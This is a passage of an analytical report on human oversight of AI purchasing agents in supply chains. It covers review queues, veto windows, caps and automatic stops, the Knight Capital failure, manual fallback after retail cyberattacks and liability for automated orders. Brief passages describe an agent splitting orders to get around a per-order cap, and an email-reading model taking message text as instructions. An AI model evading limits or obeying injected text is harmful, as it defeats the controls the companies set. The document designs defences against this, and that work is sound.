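| Decided from 16:00 to 17:30, at $4,500 | 3.9% | 14.2% |
| Decided after 17:30 | 1.1%, at $11,800 on average | 40.7%, at $19,930 on average |
| Average cost if the truck is late | $1,445 | $9,286 |
| Times 80%, since false signals cost nothing | $1,156 | $7,429 |
| Plus $10 for the reviewer | $1,166 | $7,439 |
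| Compared with $1,200 for acting at once | $34 gained | $6,239 lost |

To keep the calculation short, the table leaves out transfers that arrive slightly late. Allowing them raises the gain at λ = 5 to $57 and lowers the loss at λ = 5.8 to $6,181, so the conclusion is the same.

Now suppose the agent announces the transfer at 13:00 and orders it at 15:55 unless the reviewer objects. A real delay costs $1,200 whether or not she has looked. If the signal is false, she saves $1,200, provided she reaches the case within 2 hours 55 minutes. At λ = 5 she has a 94.6% chance of doing so, so the expected saving is 0.2 × $1,200 × 0.946 = $227, or $217 after paying for her time. At λ = 5.8 the chance is 44.2%, and the gain is $106 − $10 = $96.

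| Gain per case over acting at once | λ = 5 | λ = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | $34 | −$6,239 |
| Veto window until 14:00 | $142 | $34 |
| Veto window until 15:55 | $217 | $96 |
| Review afterwards | −$10 | −$10 |

The veto window works better because a slow reviewer can cause an unnecessary transfer but can't stop the production line. Waiting does no harm until 16:00, so the window should close only a few minutes before then, which leaves time for a slow booking. Review afterwards helps only if the reviewer finds a cause, such as a faulty tracking device, and so prevents later errors.

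The formula gives long-run averages. At λ = 5.8, a queue that starts empty would need weeks of uninterrupted work to reach an average of five hours, so a planner who clears her list every evening would do better than the averages in the table. Removing cases from the list once their veto window closes would also shorten the queue.

### Urgent cases first, and reviewers who err

The planner doesn't have to take cases in order. Suppose one of the 5.8 cases an hour is urgent and she always takes it next, after finishing the one on her desk. The average wait for an urgent case is then

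(λ/μ²) ÷ (1 − λ_urgent/μ) = (5.8/36) ÷ (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.19 hours

That is about 12 minutes, or 22 with the decision. The other cases take about six hours instead of five. Having a person approve the response to a late truck would then gain almost the full $230 (0.2 × $1,200 − $10), slightly more than the veto window gains at λ = 5. But this works only if few cases are urgent and the rest can wait most of a day. If every case is urgent, changing the order cannot shorten the average wait.

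The best position for a case also depends on which other cases are waiting. Suppose $300 is lost unless the planner takes case A first, and $1,000 is lost unless she takes case B first or second. She should take A and then B, and nothing is lost. If a case C with the same terms as B is also waiting, she should take B and C first and leave A for last, giving up the $300, even though nothing about A has changed.

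*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that when several agents share one person, no ranking that scores each task separately is always best. An example is a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase. An agent that lacks a specification can search old orders, carry on with other parts of the task, or ask, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each, its cost was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of common rules for when to ask. The method assumes that every answer is correct and that the system has good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed. More generally, an agent with other work to do can sometimes gain by asking early, because the person can answer while it works.

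Wrongly rejecting a transfer costs the company far more than wrongly approving one. If the reviewer approves a transfer for a truck that is on time, the company wastes $1,200. Even if she misses half of the false signals, a prompt review still gains $110 a case, provided she makes no other mistakes. But if she rejects a transfer for a truck that really is late, the cost rises from $1,200 to $24,000. Wrongly rejecting 1.3% of the real delays cancels the whole gain from the veto window. With approval before action at λ = 5, rejecting just 0.2% of them cancels the gain.

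A reviewer should object to the transfer only if she is at least 95% sure that the signal is false, because the transfer costs $1,200, or 5% of the $24,000 loss it would prevent. A company can show this 95% threshold on her screen. Without it, she might well reject a transfer because it seems more likely than not to be unnecessary.

More careful checking doesn't always help either. If the planner takes twelve minutes a case instead of ten, μ falls to 5, and at λ = 5 the queue grows without limit. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the risk of missing an error against the delay each extra minute causes for others. In the model, she reasonably checks less when the queue is long. A manager who finds hasty approvals should therefore look at the number of requests before blaming the reviewer.

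### Disruptions that arrive together

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but a storm delays many trucks at once, and a closed port affects every order due to pass through it. Errors also cluster, because one faulty data feed can spoil hundreds of proposals in the same minute.

Suppose a planner normally receives three cases an hour and can decide six, so on average she decides a case 20 minutes after it arrives. At 13:00 a storm brings 30 late trucks with the usual costs and deadlines. She handles them before anything else, at ten minutes each. The first 18 get a transfer by 16:00, the next nine need a van, and the last three are decided too late to keep their lines running. If all the signals are real, the wait costs $47,600 more than 30 immediate transfers. Her other work piles up at three cases an hour, so she needs about ten hours to clear the whole backlog (30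 ÷ (6 − 3)). Her average response time for the month would hide this delay, because on most days she answers within half an hour.

Wang and Rachev study periods in which the software becomes less reliable, which may well happen in a storm unlike any in its training data. The company then needs more review just when the planner is busiest. Wang and Rachev find that the system should send only riskier cases to people as the queue grows. When the software becomes less reliable, the system should send more cases, provided that the extra loss from errors outweighs the extra value of the planner's time. If a storm both lengthens the queue and makes the software less reliable, whether the system should send more cases or fewer depends on the costs.

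They also prove that a company can review every case above a certain risk only if, on average, such cases arrive more slowly than reviewers can handle them. Suppose three cases an hour need review in normal times and 30 in a crisis, and one planner can handle six an hour. If crises take up 10% of the time, the average is 5.7 an hour (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30), just within the planner's capacity. At 12% it is 6.2, and no rule for choosing cases can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. Even below the limit, cases may wait too long to meet a deadline at 16:00. A company should therefore plan for its worst days by training reserve reviewers and grouping cases that share a cause, so that a planner can settle 30 late trucks with a few decisions.

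### What happens when nobody answers

Besanson requires the software to treat an unanswered request as a refusal. In his example, any purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 10 minutes for a manager, and the software denies it if no manager has decided by then. He argues that if the software went ahead without an answer, the approval step would be meaningless whenever there were too many requests to review in time.

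Denying every request that goes unanswered for ten minutes can block most of them. If one planner can decide an average of six requests an hour (μ = 6) and five arrive (λ = 5), she would answer only 15% within ten minutes (1 − e^(−1/6)), and the software would deny the other 85%. Even with no queue, she would finish only 63% in time, because an average request takes her ten minutes. A limit that short needs several reviewers who decide quickly.

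Wang and Rachev's model does the opposite and automates more as the queue grows. The conflict disappears if each kind of decision has its own default, chosen by comparing the two possible mistakes. For the late truck, the agent should act, because acting risks an unnecessary transfer at an expected cost of $240 (0.2 × $1,200), while refusing risks a stopped line at an expected cost of $18,240 (0.8 × $22,800). For a new supplier with a week to spare, the agent should wait, because refusing loses a few days, while acting mistakenly costs $50,000.

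Using a single default whenever a person doesn't answer can cause problems, whether the default is to wait or to act. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early office system in which software agents rescheduled meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an agent that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the agents act after five minutes without a reply, and one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.

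Their remedy was a small action that gains time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes instead of cancelling it. In a supply chain, an agent could reserve a truck that it can release free of charge, order one day's stock instead of a month's, or ask the supplier to keep a quote open. There also needs to be a limit on repeating these steps, because one of the agents postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

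If no one is on duty between 22:00 and 06:00, a veto window that closes at 03:00 leaves the agent free to act alone. If the company would not openly allow that, it should wake someone or extend the window to the morning.

### Gartner, the advocates and the critics

The research and advisory company Gartner predicts that by 2031 agents will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention (*60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Will Be Resolved Without Human Intervention*, 2026). For now, however, it recommends fully automating only low-risk decisions, because the technology is immature and there are gaps in the data, and using AI to support human judgment when the stakes are higher. Gartner (2025) had already advised companies to sort planning decisions by type and fully automate only those where a person adds little.

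The advice fits the approval rule, but the forecast is hard to test because the press release doesn't define "disruption" or explain where the 60% comes from. If late trucks count as disruptions, agents could reach 60% while people still handle every port closure.

A more recent Gartner forecast sounds much more cautious. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2030, only 5% of organisations that automate some of their supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. The earlier forecast counts disruptions, while this one counts organisations and their planning decisions. Both could be right if agents resolve many small problems in transport and warehouses while people keep control of planning. A company should not treat the 60% in the earlier forecast as a target for its planning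 department.

Advocates of autonomous agents want them to act within limits that people set beforehand. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, recommend that companies define decision rights, thresholds and how the agent refers decisions to a person before a disruption occurs. In their plan, people first validate the agent's proposals, and its autonomy grows as the system learns from their decisions. They concede that a badly governed system makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and software could all compete for the same suppliers and trucks. *Assured autonomy* (2025), an academic paper on operations research, calls for stricter controls. It recommends that designers build in limits on stock flows and capacity and test them with deliberately difficult scenarios, because sensible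 local actions can destabilise a supply chain when information and goods arrive late.

Critics doubt that an agent can have enough information to decide. TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain*, an opinion article by a director at Wiliot, argues that agents should advise people rather than operate the supply chain. A sudden rise in stock may be preparation for a promotion that most of the company hasn't heard about. A buyer may tolerate a late supplier because of a delicate negotiation. An agent that sees only the stock and the delay would misjudge both.

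This argument is stronger for the supplier under negotiation than for most late trucks, where a secret plan is unlikely to make a stopped line desirable. Missing context makes the agent more likely to be wrong for certain suppliers, products and weeks. Managers could mark those as "ask first" without giving the reason, though they would have to remember to do so. The article says that running a supply chain takes millions of consequential decisions a day, far too many for people to approve one by one. It also predicts that contained environments will automate quickly.

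All three positions come from sources with commercial interests. Gartner sells research and events about autonomous supply chains, and its *Supply Chain Management Software with Agentic AI Will Grow to $53 Billion* (2026) forecasts that spending on such software will reach $53 billion by 2030. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells planning software. Wiliot sells sensor tags, and the critical article presents continuous physical sensing as the prerequisite for more autonomy.

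MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* summarises a survey of 1,000 executives by the consultancy Capgemini. In it, 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, and about 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions. The 84% figure doesn't distinguish between approving each decision beforehand, objecting within a veto window and checking a sample afterwards. Compared with acting at once on a late truck at λ = 5.8, approval loses $6,239, a veto window until 15:55 gains $96 and review afterwards loses $10.

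### Widening authority step by step

Gartner and the advocates agree that a company should start small and expand. For each kind of decision, it can first require approval, then allow a veto window, then review decisions afterwards, and only then permit larger amounts. It can also give the agent new kinds of work. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority to interpret a situation, to plan and act within set boundaries, and to coordinate other agents or departments, with the last giving the most influence over the whole system. An agent could sort carriers' messages long before it is allowed to book a truck.

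The approval rule shows how good a record has to be. Approval stops paying when the agent's error rate falls below

cost of asking ÷ (share of errors caught × loss per error)

For a new supplier in the earlier table, that is 1,000 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000) = 2.5%. If the true error rate were 2.5%, the agent would decide 119 cases without an error only about 5% of the time (0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). So 119 correct decisions in a row are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. The next table shows the same calculation for all five decisions.

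| Decision | Approval stops paying below | Correct decisions needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Rebook a carrier | 22.9% | 12 |
| Move stock between warehouses | 19.8% | 14 |
| Repeat an order of the usual size | 7.5% | 39 |
| Order from a new supplier | 2.5% | 119 |
| Cancel a contract | 1.6% | 191 |

An agent that rebooks carriers could build a long enough record to act without approval within days. A company that takes on ten new suppliers a year would need almost twelve years to collect 119 cases, and one that cancels five contracts a year would need 38 years. Real cases will never accumulate fast enough for these decisions, so people should keep making them unless the possible loss becomes much smaller. A single mistake by the agent would also raise the number of new-supplier cases needed from 119 to roughly 190.

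The record should be based on outcomes rather than approvals, so someone has to check later whether the truck was late and the transfer was needed. The cases should also include some busy days, planted errors and at least one real or simulated crisis, because twelve rebookings in a calm week are little evidence of how the agent would perform in a storm. Even a long clean record is weak evidence about rare and very large losses, so the agent should be allowed to act alone only up to a fixed amount.

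With stock transfers, for example, the company could require approval until the agent has made 14 correct proposals, then switch to a veto window. The window costs $40 a case, so it is worth its cost only while the error rate is above about 4.2% (40 ÷ 960). It takes 71 correct decisions to show that the rate is below that level. The agent could then move up to $1,200 worth of freight without review. If the company raised the limit to $3,000, it would start a new count for the larger transfers, because the agent has no record with them.

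The company must keep checking a random sample of the agent's decisions even after it grants the agent full freedom. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which studies how platforms review harmful posts, assumes that only human review reveals what a case really costs. The same is often true of freight, because an unnecessary transfer looks like any other when it arrives. Without a sample, the company would no longer know the agent's error rate or when to take authority back.

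The rule used to expand the agent's authority should also be used to reduce it. If a sample of 100 transfers contains eight errors, the error rate is well above 4.2%, and the veto window should return. The agent should also go back a step after any change that requires new tests, such as a new model version.

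## Limits, stops and reversals for actions nobody reviewed

When an agent acts without review, the cost of a fault depends on how long it runs before someone notices:

loss = actions per hour × share wrong × loss per wrong action × hours until noticed

A hypothetical distributor has an agent that places 300 orders an hour, day and night. After a software fault, 2% of its orders are duplicates, and each duplicate costs $400 to return or sell off, so the distributor loses $2,400 an hour (300 × 0.02 × $400). If the fault starts at midnight and a buyer finds it 16 hours later, the distributor has lost $38,400, compared with $2,400 if someone had found it after one hour.

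Before a disruption, the distributor can decide how much the agent may order, how fast it may order, and how soon a person or an automated system will check the orders, even though it can't know what share of them will be wrong.

### Caps on size, total and pace

The simplest hard limit is a cap per action. If the distributor holds every order above $5,000, it catches an order with two extra zeros, or one based on a lead time mistyped as 100 days instead of 10. But it misses all 96 duplicates sent in those 16 hours, because each is worth only $1,000. A cap low enough to hold them would also hold most of the correct orders.

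A cumulative cap limits what the agent can spend with one supplier in a day. Suppose the cap is $60,000, or 60 orders, and all the duplicates go to a supplier that normally gets 40 orders a day. The supplier receives six duplicates and about 1.7 proper orders an hour, so the agent reaches the cap after nearly eight hours, by which time the duplicates have cost $18,800. If the duplicates are spread across a hundred suppliers, each receives about one, and the agent never reaches a cap.

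Cumulative caps also stop an agent from getting around a per-order limit by splitting its orders. If the only limit is $5,000 per order, an agent can buy $40,000 worth of goods in eight orders. An optimizer will do this routinely, since each order satisfies the constraint. The spending cap that greatly reduced costs in the Beer Game's worst runs was cumulative.

A low spending cap can block a purchase that the distributor needs in a real shortage. Suppose a port closes on a Friday evening and the agent finds six weeks' stock at a second supplier for $40,000. The $5,000 cap holds the order until Monday. By then other customers have bought the goods, and the distributor loses $15,000 in profit. If this happens three times a year, the cap costs $45,000 a year. If the cap also prevents one mistaken $100,000 order a year that would have lost $40,000, it still costs more than it saves. A cap of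 $50,000 would allow the emergency purchases and still block the mistaken order. The distributor could also keep the lower cap and pay someone to be on call at weekends to review held orders.

A rate limit restricts how many orders the agent can send in an hour. It slows a program stuck in a loop but does not prevent errors made at the usual pace. Suppose a fault makes the agent send 10,000 orders an hour, of which 300 are right. Without a limit, the 9,700 wrong orders cost $3.88 million. With a limit of 400 an hour, filled in order of arrival, about 388 wrong orders and 12 right ones go out. The loss falls to about $155,000 an hour, but most of the right orders wait in the queue behind wrong ones. An agent that reaches its rate limit should therefore stop rather than continue at the permitted speed.

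### Automatic stops and sampled audits

An automatic stop suspends the agent when its behaviour looks unusual. The period over which it counts orders determines what it catches. The distributor's agent normally places five orders a minute, so a stop at 20 in any one minute would end the loop within about seven seconds, at a cost of about $8,000. A stop at 352 orders in an hour would take two minutes to end it, at a cost of about $137,000.

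Six duplicates an hour would trigger neither stop. If orders arrive independently, the hourly number varies with a standard deviation of about 17 (√300), so six extra orders don't stand out. Over 75 hours there are 450 duplicates, and the standard deviation of the total number of orders is 150 (√22,500). A stop set at three standard deviations of that total would trigger only then, after the distributor had lost $180,000.

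Lowering the threshold causes false stops. Even at three standard deviations, which gives the figure of 352, chance alone would stop the agent in about 12 of the year's 8,760 hours. Promotions and Monday mornings would cause more false stops. After enough of them, staff may restart the agent without looking for a cause.

Comparing two numbers that should agree catches small faults better. If the plan called for 294 orders last hour and the agent sent 300, the comparison shows the six extra orders immediately, even though 300 is a normal number. The comparison fails when the plan is wrong, because the agent's orders still match it.

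Sampled audits can catch errors that nobody foresaw. If a reviewer checks k randomly chosen orders an hour and recognises every wrong one, she finds the first after 1/(share wrong × k) hours on average. Putting that into the formula for the loss gives

average loss before the first find = orders per hour × loss per wrong order ÷ k

With ten checks an hour, the average loss is $12,000 (300 × $400 ÷ 10) whether 2% or 0.2% of orders are wrong, because rarer errors take longer to find but cost proportionally less per hour. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of wrong orders, the average loss rises to $15,000. If nobody audits at night, the losses until morning add to this.

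The next table compares the losses from a single mistaken order, the duplicates and the loop. It assumes that the duplicates all go to one supplier, and that the loop starts at midnight and spreads its orders over all suppliers in the usual proportions. Each supplier's daily cap is 1.5 times its usual total.

| Safeguard | One $100,000 order | Duplicates for 16 hours | Loop for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
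| None | $40,000 | $38,400 | $3.88 million |
| $5,000 per order | 0 | $38,400 | $3.88 million |
| Daily cap per supplier | 0 | $18,800 | $3.88 million |
| 400 orders an hour | $40,000 | $38,400 | $155,000 |
| Stop at 20 orders in a minute | $40,000 | $38,400 | $8,000 |
| Hourly comparison with the plan | $40,000 | $2,400 | $3.88 million |
| Ten audits an hour | $40,000 | about $12,000 | about $400,000 |

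The daily caps would not stop the loop in its first hour because together they allow 10,800 orders. A cap per order, a stop based on a per-minute count and an hourly comparison would limit the loss from any of these faults to $8,000 or less. None of these controls requires a person until one of them trips.

### Taking an order back

Suppose the distributor's suppliers accept free cancellations for four hours. A buyer who finds the duplicates after 16 hours can cancel only those from the last four, so the loss falls from $38,400 to $28,800. A buyer who finds them after one hour can cancel them all. A cancellation period therefore prevents a larger share of the loss when a company detects errors quickly.

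A company can create its own cancellation period by holding each order for an hour before sending it. The delay does almost no harm for routine orders, but it could be too long when booking an express van. The hold is useful only if someone or something checks the order during that hour.

When it is too late to cancel an action, a compensating action can offset the mistake. If an agent orders a product twice and the product sells every day, the agent can skip the next order, and the duplicate costs little more than storage. Surplus Christmas decorations may have to be sold at a discount, and nothing can offset an unnecessary van trip once it has been made. Before a company permits an agent to take a type of action, it should write down how to reverse that action, how long reversal remains possible and who may order it.

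Reversals can also do damage. A buyer who cancels every order placed since midnight to remove 96 duplicates also cancels 4,704 proper orders. She needs a log that lets her pick out the orders affected by the fault. She also needs to stop the agent before cancelling anything, or it will treat the cancelled orders as a new shortage and place them again.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented case of automated orders without an effective stop comes from the stock market. Knight Capital Americas was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying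 the findings.

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new software reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started the old function on the eighth server. Because the counter no longer stopped it, the function kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

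Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

The average trade was for about 100 shares (397 million ÷ 4 million), so a cap on order size would have let almost all of them through. Knight's price cap blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but most of the trades were closer than that. The cap also didn't apply to orders received before the opening, which included all 212 orders.

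Knight also had a cumulative limit of $2 million on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders. At that morning's average pace, a working limit would have tripped in about a second. Senior staff saw the account filling up, but the screen they used gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass that information to the system that was still sending them.

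Knight's software had started sending warnings to staff at 8:01, about an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 emails that contained the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Because the fault was in the old version, this activated the old function on those servers too, even though going back to the last version that worked is normally a sensible reaction.

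The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. The rule that Knight broke makes a good checklist for a purchasing agent. It requires controls that block orders above a total credit or capital limit, duplicate orders, and orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. Knight's own reviews had confirmed that its existing controls worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system failed. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, so Knight had the technical ability to add the missing stop.

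### Slower errors with physical goods

A trade takes effect at once, but a truck usually leaves hours or days after a purchase order is placed. If a purchasing agent had placed wrong orders for 45 minutes, the company could probably have cancelled most of them. It would have less time to stop payments or cancel freight bookings, since a driver may set off within an hour of the booking.

On the other hand, Knight's losses appeared on a screen within minutes, and it could sell the unwanted shares. A distributor may not learn of a duplicate order until the second delivery or invoice arrives. By then it has to find room for the goods, and perishables such as yoghurt keep losing value every day after the agent has stopped. The distributor's staff can also leave an update half installed, ignore automatic emails or set a limit that nothing enforces, as Knight's did.

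Knight's trades also moved share prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of trading volume while prices moved by more than 10%. An agent that booked every free truck in a region might push up freight rates in the same way, though this is conjecture.

### Ordering systems that went wrong in shops

No public investigation of a purchasing system seems to be nearly as detailed as the Knight order. A wrong purchase order mostly harms the company that placed it, which has little reason to tell anyone. The published retail cases rarely give both the cause and the loss.

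Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, built an automated supply chain to regain its lead in the market. *Digital disaster* (O'Brien, 2012) attributes the first loss in the company's history to this project. Shelves stood empty, but Sainsbury's had already fallen behind Tesco and Asda after years of low investment, so automation may not explain the whole loss.

Some failures occur even though each order looks normal. Potter and Disney (2010), in *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain*, studied growing order swings in Tesco's automated store ordering and identified seven replenishment algorithms. Each order in such a swing can be well below any cap. The hourly comparison with the plan doesn't reveal the swing either, because the algorithms produce the plan. To detect it, someone has to compare the variance of orders with the variance of sales.

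Software can also do what its designers intended and still disappoint customers. The Copenhagen Post's *Computerised food waste reduction systems may lead to shortages on shelves* (2018) reports that when Coop shops in Norway let computers order meat, milk and vegetables, waste fell by 10%, but some products sold out sooner. If a product usually sells 10 units a day and sometimes 15, the software recommends ordering 10. An auditor who checks the order against the software's rules will approve it. The right quantity depends on the cost of a lost sale and of a discarded packet of meat, and the designers may have left out a relevant factor.

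### False inputs

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks generated prices from test data. Knight had used the data for a weekend exercise in October 2011, and the desk was still using it on Monday morning. Knight changed that one system and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether other systems could send wrong orders, and noted that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on old data. A warehouse can record the date and source of every figure and program its agent not to act on a stock count that is too old.

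Errors in master data, the records that rarely change, such as pack sizes and lead times, affect every order until someone corrects them. If a clerk records a case of 12 jars as a single jar, an agent that needs 12 jars will order 12 cases, which cost $360 instead of $30. The order is still below the distributor's $5,000 cap, but a cap on the days of sales an order can cover would catch it, because this one covers twelve times the usual period.

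A tracking device can report a false position because of a fault, or because someone wants to hide a theft or a delay. A truck that appears to move 200 km in half an hour is easy to flag, but a false position that matches the schedule is much harder to catch because nothing in the data prompts the agent to act. Caps and stops cannot help in that case, since they restrict actions and the mistake is a failure to act. For valuable loads, the company needs an independent record, such as a scan at a depot gate.

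Fraudsters may send messages requesting payment to a new bank account, delivery to a different address or an urgent shipment. A language model that reads email may treat text in a message as an instruction, so text from outside should never be able to change the agent's permissions or limits. Staff should confirm a new bank account or address by calling a number that was on file before the message arrived.

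Identity checks can fail, so accounts also need to be monitored for unusual behaviour after login. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the head of information systems at Co-op, a British supermarket group, described an attack in April 2025. The attackers impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to get the employee's account reset. About an hour later they began using the account maliciously, and Co-op's defences restricted it within minutes, but the attackers still copied members' contact details. A purchasing agent could apply the same kind of behaviour check to a supplier who logs in with the right password but suddenly confirms ten times the usual quantity.

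### Back to pen and paper

A company can safely stop its agent only if its staff can work without it. In 2025, several food companies hit by cyberattacks took systems offline to contain the intruders. They were not stopping a faulty agent, but their staff likewise had to work without the systems they normally used.

Marks & Spencer, a British retailer of food and clothing, discovered its attackers on 19 April. It disconnected its warehouse systems, and staff took over forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. The shops stayed open, though some had empty shelves. Its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that food sales rose by 7.8% while the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company attributes the lower margin largely to markdowns and waste while it allocated stock by hand, which it did to protect availability and suppliers.

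At its earlier profit margin, the food business would have earned roughly £140 million more (£89.1 million ÷ 2.0% × 3.1%). This is an upper estimate of what manual allocation cost, because some of the difference comes from a new packaging levy and higher payroll taxes. M&S's better-known estimate of £300 million in lost profit, before insurance, also includes losses from the weeks without an online shop.

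Greencore, a sandwich maker that supplies M&S, shows how the waste could arise. It went back to pen and paper and increased its deliveries by a fifth, according to the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack* (2025). Its chief executive said that without the usual detailed forecasts, Greencore was sending the shops everything they needed "and some more". People could keep food on most shelves without the software, but they tended to send too much.

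M&S's chairman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years. Many had presumably never learned them. The Grocer reports that defrost alarms in chiller cabinets were also affected, so staff checked temperatures frequently. The company's top lawyer advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper.

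Accounts differ on how well M&S had prepared. An anonymous insider said it had no continuity plan for such an attack, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos*. The chairman said M&S had run simulations the year before, but that they were nothing like the real event. Both may be right, because a company can run simulations for its directors without planning how its shops would order stock during an attack.

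For about two weeks, Co-op used continuity plans for food orders to its stores. Its company secretary told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that paper systems were available but that what mattered was how often a company tests them. The preparation that helped most was settling beforehand how to make decisions under pressure. Co-op also had to consider priority for its "lifeline" stores, in places such as the Scottish islands where customers have no other shop nearby. A company can list its priority stores before a disruption.

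In the United States, the grocery wholesaler United Natural Foods (UNFI) noticed intruders on 5 June and shut its online ordering platform the next day. The Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network’s vulnerability* reports that employees in some warehouses took orders with pen and paper. UNFI (2025) said on 13 June that most of its distribution centres were shipping again, partly through manual workarounds. Nearly two weeks after the attack, shops were using a temporary ordering system that Twin Cities Business' *The UNFI Debacle* calls "subpar". UNFI (2025) said on 26 June that it had restored its core systems. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics (2025) puts the lost sales at $350 million or more, in addition to the costs of manual work and outside experts.

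The shops that UNFI supplied also had to improvise. The co-owner of Darlings Grocery in Wisconsin, which gets about two thirds of its products from UNFI, told Grocery Dive that he noticed the problem when an order wasn't confirmed. An agent that counted the order as placed would have planned for the delivery. The co-owner bought conventional goods elsewhere but struggled to decide how much to buy, because his customers would probably stop buying them once the organic ones returned.

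Other shops' options depended on arrangements they had made earlier. A cooperative in Washington state already bought from dozens of local suppliers. A Connecticut chain could use other suppliers only for goods that its main distributor didn't offer. A Pennsylvania grocer stayed almost fully stocked after trade contacts led it to a new wholesaler, though its co-owner said replacements are not usually easy to find.

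A company can also lose its ordering software through an attack on the software's supplier. In November 2024, attackers hit Blue Yonder, which provides supply chain systems to many retailers. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* lists the British chains Morrisons and Sainsbury's among those affected. Morrisons switched to backup processes but still ran short of fresh produce, and its chief executive said this hurt Christmas sales. Companies that rent the same agent could all lose it on the same day and then search by phone for the same substitute goods.

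People ordering by hand cannot match an agent's volume. If five buyers at the invented distributor each place 20 orders an hour for eight hours, they place 800 a day, about a ninth of the agent's 7,200. The distributor has to decide beforehand which 800 orders matter most. For the rest, it can agree with suppliers that they will repeat last week's delivery until they hear otherwise. Buyers also need a recent copy of stock levels, average sales and suppliers' phone numbers that they can open when the main systems are down.

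A regular exercise, such as one day a quarter in which one warehouse works without the agent, shows whether the copy is usable and how many orders people can place. The exercise should include restarting the agent, because after two weeks on paper the stock records no longer match the shelves, and an agent that starts from them may reorder goods that have already arrived. Staff should first enter the paper orders and count the most important items, then let the agent resume with low caps.

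## Who answers for a decision no person saw

In a hypothetical case, a shop chain's agent orders 100 units of a product every night at $12 each. One night it orders 1,000, and the supplier's software accepts within a second. By the time a buyer reads the confirmation, the chain can no longer cancel for free. It owes the supplier $12,000 instead of $1,200, unless contract law releases it from the order.

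### When a mistaken order binds the buyer

The Model Law on Automated Contracting covers orders placed by automated systems (UNCITRAL, 2025). UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted it in 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an order to whoever uses the system to place it, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it.

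UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, so the chain can't argue that the agent, rather than the chain, placed the order. The chain may have a claim against the software company that runs the agent, but UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves that to other law.

Under Article 8, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. However, countries can omit this article, and the parties can exclude it by contract.

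Buyers may struggle to show that they could not have expected such an order. If the chain's own tests produced a tenfold order in one run out of twenty, the chain has a weak case. Skipping the tests would not help much, because the question is what the chain could reasonably have expected, not what it did expect. Whether the supplier should have noticed the error depends largely on past orders. An order for 1,000 units looks like an error if the chain has ordered between 80 and 120 for two years, but not if it orders ten times its usual amount before every promotion.

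### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on a similar mistake in cryptocurrency trading in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which stopped making new offers. B2C2, another trader, had programmed its software to sell ether, another cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin per unit whenever there were too few other offers to base a price on. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

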